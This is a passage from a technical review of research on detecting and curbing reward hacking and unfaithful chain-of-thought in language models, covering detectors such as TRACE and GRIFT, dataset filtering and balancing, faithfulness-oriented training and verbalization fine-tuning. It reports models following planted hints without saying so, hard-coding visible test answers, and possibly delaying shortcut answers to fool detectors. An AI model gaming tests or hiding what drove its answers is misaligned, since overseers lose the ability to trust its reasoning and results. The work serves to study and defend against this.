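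Difficulty also affects whether a model follows an error in its chain of thought. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a correct chain, deleted the rest and let Gemma-2-9B continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, where the model's normal accuracy was 86.5%, and in 40.9% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, where it was 57.9%. The edits differed between the two datasets, but the contrast was sharper when only numbers were altered, with 64.5% of errors carrying through to the answer on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. A planted cue can produce the same pattern as an easy question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that when a cue was added, most of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning steps were inconsequential.

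Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers: 600 to easy questions, 300 to hard questions by working them out, and 100 to hard questions by a shortcut. A detector that flags every answer the model reaches early would flag the 600 and the 100, so only 14% of its flags would be right. If it were applied only to the hard questions, all of its flags would be right. Researchers therefore need to compare questions that are similarly difficult for the model being tested, since a problem that is hard for a 3-billion-parameter model may be trivial for a larger one.

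The TRACE threshold does not identify which correct answers came from a shortcut, because it is one average for the whole dataset. A model that uses no shortcut might also start to answer earlier because training has made it better at the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found little sign of this. The scores of models trained without a shortcut stayed flat with one training method and fell with another. They also suggest comparing the model's performance on questions known to be clean before and after training.

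Difficulty may even have worked against TRACE in the labelled data. The counterfactual test labels an answer honest if the model can still reach it despite a wrong hint, and a hack otherwise. The honest group therefore probably contained the easier problems, yet TRACE still separated the two groups. In an ordinary dataset, a shortcut may be just as common among easy questions as among hard ones, and there are no such labels to check TRACE's results against.

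The cleanest comparison is between several attempts at the same problem, because this holds difficulty constant. *HackTrace* (2026) uses this comparison to detect cheating in written code and reports an AUROC of 0.998. A simple statistical model with 22 features reached 0.985, so the cheating in that dataset was easy to recognise even among attempts at the same problem. This approach works only if the model cheats on some attempts at a problem but not others, and if someone can label the attempts.

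### Grouping responses by their gradients

GRIFT, short for Gradient Fingerprint, does not depend on when the answer appears. Wang, Pham and colleagues compute the gradient of each written response, which gives the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to make that text more likely after that question. They expect shortcut responses and honest ones to pull the weights in different directions, even if the texts look alike. The method has five steps:

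1. Choose the five layers where the model's internal state changes most, and attach a small set of extra weights to them.
2. Compute the gradient for those extra weights only, compress it to 1,024 numbers and scale it to a standard length. This is the fingerprint.
3. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearer of two centres.
4. Show a strong language model, standing in for a human expert, the 16 responses closest to each centre. The cluster with fewer apparent hacks becomes the honest one.
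5. Score each response by its squared distances dₕ and dₛ to the hack centre and the honest centre.

The score is e^(−dₕ) / (e^(−dₕ) + e^(−dₛ)). A response with dₕ = 0.4 and dₛ = 1.0 scores about 0.65, so it probably belongs with the hacks.

GRIFT had an F1 of about 80% on AR-LSAT with Qwen3-4B, compared with about 60% for TRACE and 40% for Qwen2.5-72B used as a text monitor. On programming, the figures were about 80%, 60% and 10%, respectively. On mathematics with planted numbers, GRIFT scored 77% after 5 training steps and 76% after 10, while neither TRACE nor the text monitor exceeded 53% in the early steps.

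Guessing can also give a detector a surprisingly high F1. Wang, Pham and colleagues do not state whether their F1 treats hacks or honest responses as the positive class, but they give the size of each group in a separate comparison of text features. If those groups match the ones used for detection, the guessing baselines after 10 steps are as follows.

| | AR-LSAT | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Responses labelled as hacks | 201 of 248 | 69 of 394 |
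| GRIFT's F1 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Call everything a hack (F1 for finding hacks) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Call everything honest (F1 for finding honest responses) | 0.32 | 0.90 |

If the F1 is for a single class, GRIFT does worse than a constant answer on one of the two datasets and much better on the other, whichever class was used. If the F1 averages over both classes, a constant answer scores below 0.5 and GRIFT beats it on both datasets. Reporting AUROC would have avoided this ambiguity. GRIFT still outperforms TRACE and the text monitor, but it is hard to say how good 80% is without knowing how the F1 was defined.

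Another problem with the AR-LSAT result is that the labels are GPT-5's strict verdicts on the reasoning, because there was no hint to remove. The score therefore measures how well GRIFT reproduces those verdicts. When GPT-5 labels an honest attempt with one mistake as a hack, TRACE loses points even if it correctly finds that the answer came late.

The inspection in step 4 is also accurate enough only to tell which cluster is cleaner. On programming, the language model labeled 94% to 100% of the inspected responses in the honest cluster as clean, but only 55% to 59% were clean under the counterfactual test.

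GRIFT performs poorly when most responses use the shortcut. By step 20 of the mathematics training, 92% of responses did, and its F1 had fallen to 0.16. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it splits these responses between both clusters instead of isolating the few that did not use the shortcut. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that early detection matters more, because there is still time to intervene. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, CONFLENS and TRACE improved as shortcut use became more dominant. A developer who does not know how common the shortcut is therefore has reason to run more than one detector.

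### Using GRIFT to choose training examples

Wang, Pham and colleagues used GRIFT to remove suspected hacks from their AR-LSAT model's correct responses, then trained the model further on the rest. They also tried TRACE as the filter, and ran the same experiment on mathematics and programming, each time starting from a model in which hacking did not yet dominate. The mathematics and programming columns show true accuracy, which requires a correct answer both when the hint is right and when it is wrong. The AR-LSAT column shows ordinary test accuracy. All figures are percentages.

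| Training | Mathematics | Programming | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Random correct responses | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Selected with TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Selected with GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Trained without the shortcut | 48.4 | 36.5 | not defined |

GRIFT gave the best result on mathematics, programming and logic. On mathematics, 88% of the responses it selected passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. Its lead over TRACE in the final results was about 9 of 440 mathematics problems, 21 of 271 programming problems and 7 of 230 logic questions. Only the programming lead is large enough to be fairly convincing, and even there the model closed less than a quarter of the gap between its starting point and clean training. On programming, selecting at random or with TRACE left the model worse than before, so keeping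 every correct answer can reinforce the shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with reward models, which score responses in place of human raters. The reward models accepted many shortcut responses because the reasoning looked good. The researchers then added a sentence to each response that CONFLENS had flagged, warning that the response might not match the model's internal decision. With this warning, the reward models accepted fewer shortcut responses, and the accuracy of the accepted answers did not fall.

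A more direct approach would be to penalise early answers during reinforcement learning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues have not tested this, but they expect it to backfire because the model could learn to give the shortcut answer only after the full chain of thought. Its TRACE score would then fall even though it still used the shortcut.

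## What makes a model use the steps it writes?

Detectors such as TRACE and GRIFT find suspicious answers after a model has written them. Developers can also change the data or the training, either to remove the shortcut so that the model has to work the problem out, or to get the model to state the shortcut when it uses one. A model that writes "this problem is numbered 24, so the answer is 24" has stated its shortcut but hasn't worked the problem out. Removing the shortcut doesn't guarantee faithful steps, because the model may still skip them.

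The remedies mentioned so far are less noisy steps, questions that are harder to answer directly, data that had passed an audit, and training examples chosen by GRIFT.

### Throwing out questions that a model can guess

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes how its developers chose questions for reinforcement learning. They had noticed that some complex problems have simple answers, which a model can reach through wrong reasoning. They therefore excluded all multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. They then had a model guess the answer to each remaining question without writing any reasoning, and discarded the question if any of eight guesses was right. They found that eight guesses were enough to remove most easily guessed problems.

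If each guess is independently right with probability g, a question survives the filter with probability (1 − g)⁸.

| Possible answers, all equally likely | Chance that one guess is right | Questions that survive eight guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 16.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 66.3% |
| 38 | 2.6% | 80.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.2% |

Eight blind guesses at a five-option question include the right letter about 83% of the time. A filter that removes every question guessed correctly within eight tries would therefore cut the 1,000 AR-LSAT questions from the GRIFT experiments to about 168, and those would remain by chance, not because they were better. This is a good reason to exclude multiple-choice questions by format, as the Kimi developers did. The 83% figure assumes independent guesses. If the model repeated the same letter eight times, the filter would remove only about 20%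 of the questions.

The filter also removes questions that the model can solve without writing out steps. Losing them matters little here, because written steps add little to a model's performance on those questions.

A more serious weakness is that the filter tests one question at a time, while a dataset shortcut is a property of the whole set. In the invented set of 100 word problems with answers from 0 to 19, 70 have the answer 5. A model that has never seen the set might guess evenly among the 20 numbers. The filter would then discard about a third of the problems regardless of their answers, and about 70% of the remaining answers would still be 5. The model learns that 5 is a good guess only during training, after the filter has run. Repeating the filter partway through training or counting the answers would catch this.

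Guessability filters are still in use. In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of mathematics problems and filtered it by guessability, verifiability and difficulty. They were testing a way to save memory during long reasoning, so their comparisons don't show the filter's effect.

Filtering by difficulty does not rule out puzzles that a model can pass by guessing. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model on 400 puzzle generators, each starting at a difficulty where the model succeeded about half the time. The model tried each puzzle 16 times. The difficulty went up if more than 70% of the attempts succeeded, and down only if all of them failed. On a puzzle with two possible answers, a model that guessed at random would also succeed half the time. It would move up after about 3.8% of puzzles and down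 after about one in 65,000, so the puzzles would slowly get harder even though the model was only guessing.

### Balancing the answers

In the invented set, always answering 5 earns more reward than working through the problems unless the model can solve more than 70% of them. If all 20 answers were equally common, that threshold would fall to 5%, and with 1,000 equally common answers it would be 0.1%.

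Adding possible answers helps only if the dataset uses them. An open-ended question can have any number as its answer, but if 70% of the answers in the dataset are 5, a model can still be right 70% of the time by always guessing 5. The format may still matter, as Jin and colleagues found when they compared two-option and open-ended versions of the same problems.

Balancing the answers across the whole set is also not enough if some feature of the question still predicts the answer. For example, all 20 answers could be equally common while every problem with the word "refund" had the answer 0. The answers have to be balanced for each value of each such feature, and there may be a great many.

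### Regularities that belong to the problem

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, argue that no one can balance a dataset to remove every shortcut. They generated logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether a query ("Alice is kind") follows from facts ("Alice is calm") and rules ("if calm and proud, then kind"). They used BERT, an older language model, which answered only true or false and wrote no steps. They set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle of up to ten reasoning steps, which proved that it is large enough for the task.

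The researchers generated puzzles in two ways. In the first, they drew the facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were true. In the second, they chose which statements would be true and then drew facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce any puzzle in the set, so a model that had learned logic should do well on both. The table gives percentage accuracy on six-step puzzles, where random guessing would get about 50%.

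| Training puzzles | Tested on rules-first puzzles | Tested on truth-first puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5 | 57.3 |
| Truth first | 69.2 | 99.0 |
| Rules first, with the number of rules balanced | 97.0 | 68.1 |

One cause is that a puzzle with more rules offers more ways to prove a statement. In the rules-first data, 92.7% of the queries in puzzles with 80 rules were true. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so true statements will be more common in puzzles with more rules in almost any natural collection, even a carefully annotated one.

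To balance the number of rules, the researchers generated ten times as many puzzles as they needed and discarded the excess, so that about half the puzzles at each rule count, up to 80, were true. This raised accuracy on the truth-first puzzles by about 11 points. The original model's accuracy on six-step puzzles also fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when the puzzles came from the balanced set, which suggests that it had been using the number of rules to predict the answer. BERT writes no reasoning, so balancing must have changed its internal computation in this case.

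Balancing several features together quickly increases the amount of data needed. If the rarer label makes up a share m of the puzzles with some feature value, balancing the labels while keeping the same number of puzzles requires starting with 1/(2m) times as many. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% of the queries were true, so balancing them requires about 5.5 times the data. This rises to 20 times if the average rule length is also fixed, and to 55.6 times if the number of rules is fixed as well. These are lower bounds, because each covers only one combination of values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all the statistical features together is infeasible.

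That conclusion is too strong for two reasons. The first is that so many puzzles have to be generated because they are drawn at random and most are discarded. They could instead be written in pairs. For example, if a puzzle states that Alice is calm and that calm people are kind, the query "Alice is kind" is true. Changing the rule to "proud people are kind" makes the query false, provided nothing else makes Alice proud or kind. Both puzzles have the same number of facts and rules, and their rules are the same length. Across a set of such pairs, the query is true for exactly half the puzzles with any given shared feature or combination of shared features, and each pair requires generating only two puzzles.

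Pairs can have their own shortcuts. If the program always breaks the last rule in the proof, a model needs to check only that rule. But pairs also allow a stricter reward. If the model earns a point only when it gets both members right, always answering "true" earns nothing, and guessing at random earns a point 25% of the time.

The other reason is that some reasoning problems have no such regularities. In the group products of He and colleagues, for instance, knowing all but one of the elements doesn't help predict the answer better than chance. The pattern in the number of rules is a property of logical proof and need not apply to every kind of reasoning.

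More recent evidence suggests that the form of the data matters as well as its balance. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, models learned either a general method or a shortcut from the same problems, depending on the order of the equations.

### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

Even if a dataset has no easy shortcut, an outcome reward does not require the model to use its written steps. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles. They measured the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) by cutting the chain after each token and comparing the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the full chain. CIR is the average difference, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is near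 0 if the model could have given the answer from the start.

Training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended below 0.1. CIR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On the tasks where the chains mattered least after training, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. As with the other early-answer measures, a low CIR can reflect either a shortcut or an easy task.

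Yu and colleagues report two remedies. The first is a small amount of supervised training on good chains before reinforcement learning. The second is to add CIR and another score, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), to the reward. To compute SR, they delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times. The combined reward raised both scores and matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

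It is harder to say whether this changed the computation. Yu and colleagues note that CIR is similar to TRACE, so rewarding a high CIR carries the risk that Wang, Joshi and colleagues saw in penalising early answers. A model could score well by delaying a shortcut answer until the end of the chain.

SR offers some protection, because a chain of filler would give the other model no useful information. But a model could copy 12 from the prompt and write "one more than 11", which would survive the deletion. SR also requires only that the two answers match. If the other model gives the same common answer both times, the chain scores 1 even if it contains no useful reasoning. SR could therefore be too high on guessable data. A better test would be to edit the chains after training and check whether the answers change as predicted.

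### Making the direct route harder to learn

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes training methods that leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. The idea is that information should pass from the prompt P to the chain C and from there to the answer A, without going directly from P to A. This gives three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
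- **Completeness:** once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain that openly copies a planted number can meet all three. If the model copies the number without saying so and its chain points to another answer, the chain fails on completeness, because only the prompt explains the model's answer.

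The paper compares four changes to GRPO. Each changes only how the model's weights are updated, so the model writes responses and receives rewards as usual.

- The update mask stops the answer from attending to the prompt while the program computes the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that attention in place but prevents training from strengthening it.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the chain contribute directly to the changes in the weights.
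- FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt.

For FACT, the program first finds the direction in which a small change to that representation would increase the training loss L. It then moves every number in the representation by a fixed amount ε in that direction:

δ = ε × sign(∇L)

Finally, it recomputes the loss with the disturbed prompt and updates the weights. This makes the prompt a less reliable source, much as random numbers in the question made the small arithmetic models rely more on the written step. But the model also needs the prompt to write the chain, so the disturbance affects both routes.

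In the first experiment, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems with a hint that "a Stanford professor guessed" some number. The hint was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often and rarely wrote the hinted number in its chain. All four methods made the model write the hinted number more often, but only CoT Gradient also made it much more accurate when the hint was wrong.

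The mention rate is weak evidence of disclosure because it counts any chain that contains the hinted number. A model that ignored the hint and calculated every answer correctly would "mention" it at least 75% of the time. The researchers got better evidence that the computation changed by altering the number in either the prompt or the chain and measuring how far the answer probabilities moved. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly dominated the answer. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the chain affected the answer about as much as the prompt did, or more. FACT's improvement was less consistent.

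In the second experiment, Gemma3-4B repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests that it could see. With every training method, it learned to write a lookup table of the visible tests and their answers. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The ordinary model and the one trained with the gradient mask almost never showed the table in their chains. Models trained with the other three methods showed it much more often, most consistently with CoT Gradient. A 12-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Copying the table from the chain into the answer may be a real change in how the model produced the answer, even though the program was no better.

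The third experiment tested only CoT Gradient, on Qwen2.5-7B. The training problems had no hints, and the researchers added wrong ones afterwards. The model followed these hints about as often as the ordinary model did, and was equally accurate without them. When it followed a hint, its implicit mention rate was about 90%, while the ordinary model's rate fell during training. If this rate again counts the hinted number, it has a similar problem, because any chain that ends with the hinted answer contains that number. The rate of explicit acknowledgement is more informative. It stayed stable with CoT Gradient but fell with ordinary training.

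Even if the answer can't attend to the prompt, information from the prompt can still reach it without appearing in the text. When a transformer writes its answer, it reads the internal states at earlier positions as well as the words, and the states in the chain already contain information from the prompt. A planted number could therefore reach the answer through those states without appearing in the chain. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the model the text of the chain without the prompt.

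The paper's main measure of dependence adds up the answer's sensitivity to every token in the chain and divides by the total, so longer chains score higher even if each token matters no more than before. The researchers validated their measures by checking whether they ranked two models in the right order, but any measure has a 50% chance of passing that test by luck.

### Teaching a model to admit what it used

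Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, accept that a model may learn the shortcut and try to get its reasoning to mention it. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), takes place before reinforcement learning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B exam questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers, and collected the cases where it followed a cue without mentioning it. Claude 4 Sonnet then edited the reasoning that Llama had written for the same question without the cue, so that it followed the cue and acknowledged doing so. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the edited reasoning.

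VFT used two cues, such as a black square beside an option. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with seven cues, and on 90% of the questions they rewarded the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. For comparison, they also trained one model with no preparation and another that had first learned to ignore cues. The table gives averages for the five cues that VFT did not use. Undisclosed use is the share of all responses that follow the cue without saying so.

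| Preparation | States the cue, before → after reinforcement learning | Undisclosed use, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Learning to ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| VFT | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

Learning to ignore cues worked best until the reward began to favour them, and then it gave the worst result. All three models eventually followed the cues at least 99% of the time, so VFT did not remove the shortcut. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three cues left out of the reinforcement learning, the models still learned to follow those cues about 70% of the time. Undisclosed use was 15% with VFT and 63% with no preparation.

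The reward did not depend on whether the model mentioned the cue, yet after VFT the rate of mentions more than doubled during reinforcement learning. Turpin and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was easier for the model to learn when it reasoned about it openly. If chains that mentioned the cue reached the rewarded answer more often, training would have made such chains more common. The mention may have helped produce the answer, at least early in training. Their tests can't confirm this because they change the cue in the prompt but not the chain. If someone changed the "C" in "I have a hint that the answer is C" to "D" in the chain and the answer also changed to D, that would clearly show that the model used the sentence to reach its answer.

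A model's disclosure that a cue influenced its answer can be accurate even if the disclosure did not help produce the answer, and that may be enough for someone monitoring the model. But disclosures have to distinguish answers that depended on the cue from answers that did not. The researchers measured this with balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model states a cue that it used and how often it stays silent about one that it did not use. A model that always or never mentions the cue scores 50%. VFT scored 68% before reinforcement learning and peaked at 77%, then fell to 57% as the model began to say almost every time that the cue had influenced it. If it was stating about 94% of the cues it used by then, it stayed silent only about a fifth of the time when the cue had made no difference.

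Turpin and colleagues attribute this partly to their artificial setting, where nearly every question rewarded following the cue. A more realistic mixture might preserve the distinction, but they did not test one. They also warn that the method could backfire with complicated shortcuts that a model can exploit only by planning in writing. Training a model to write about exploits could lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.
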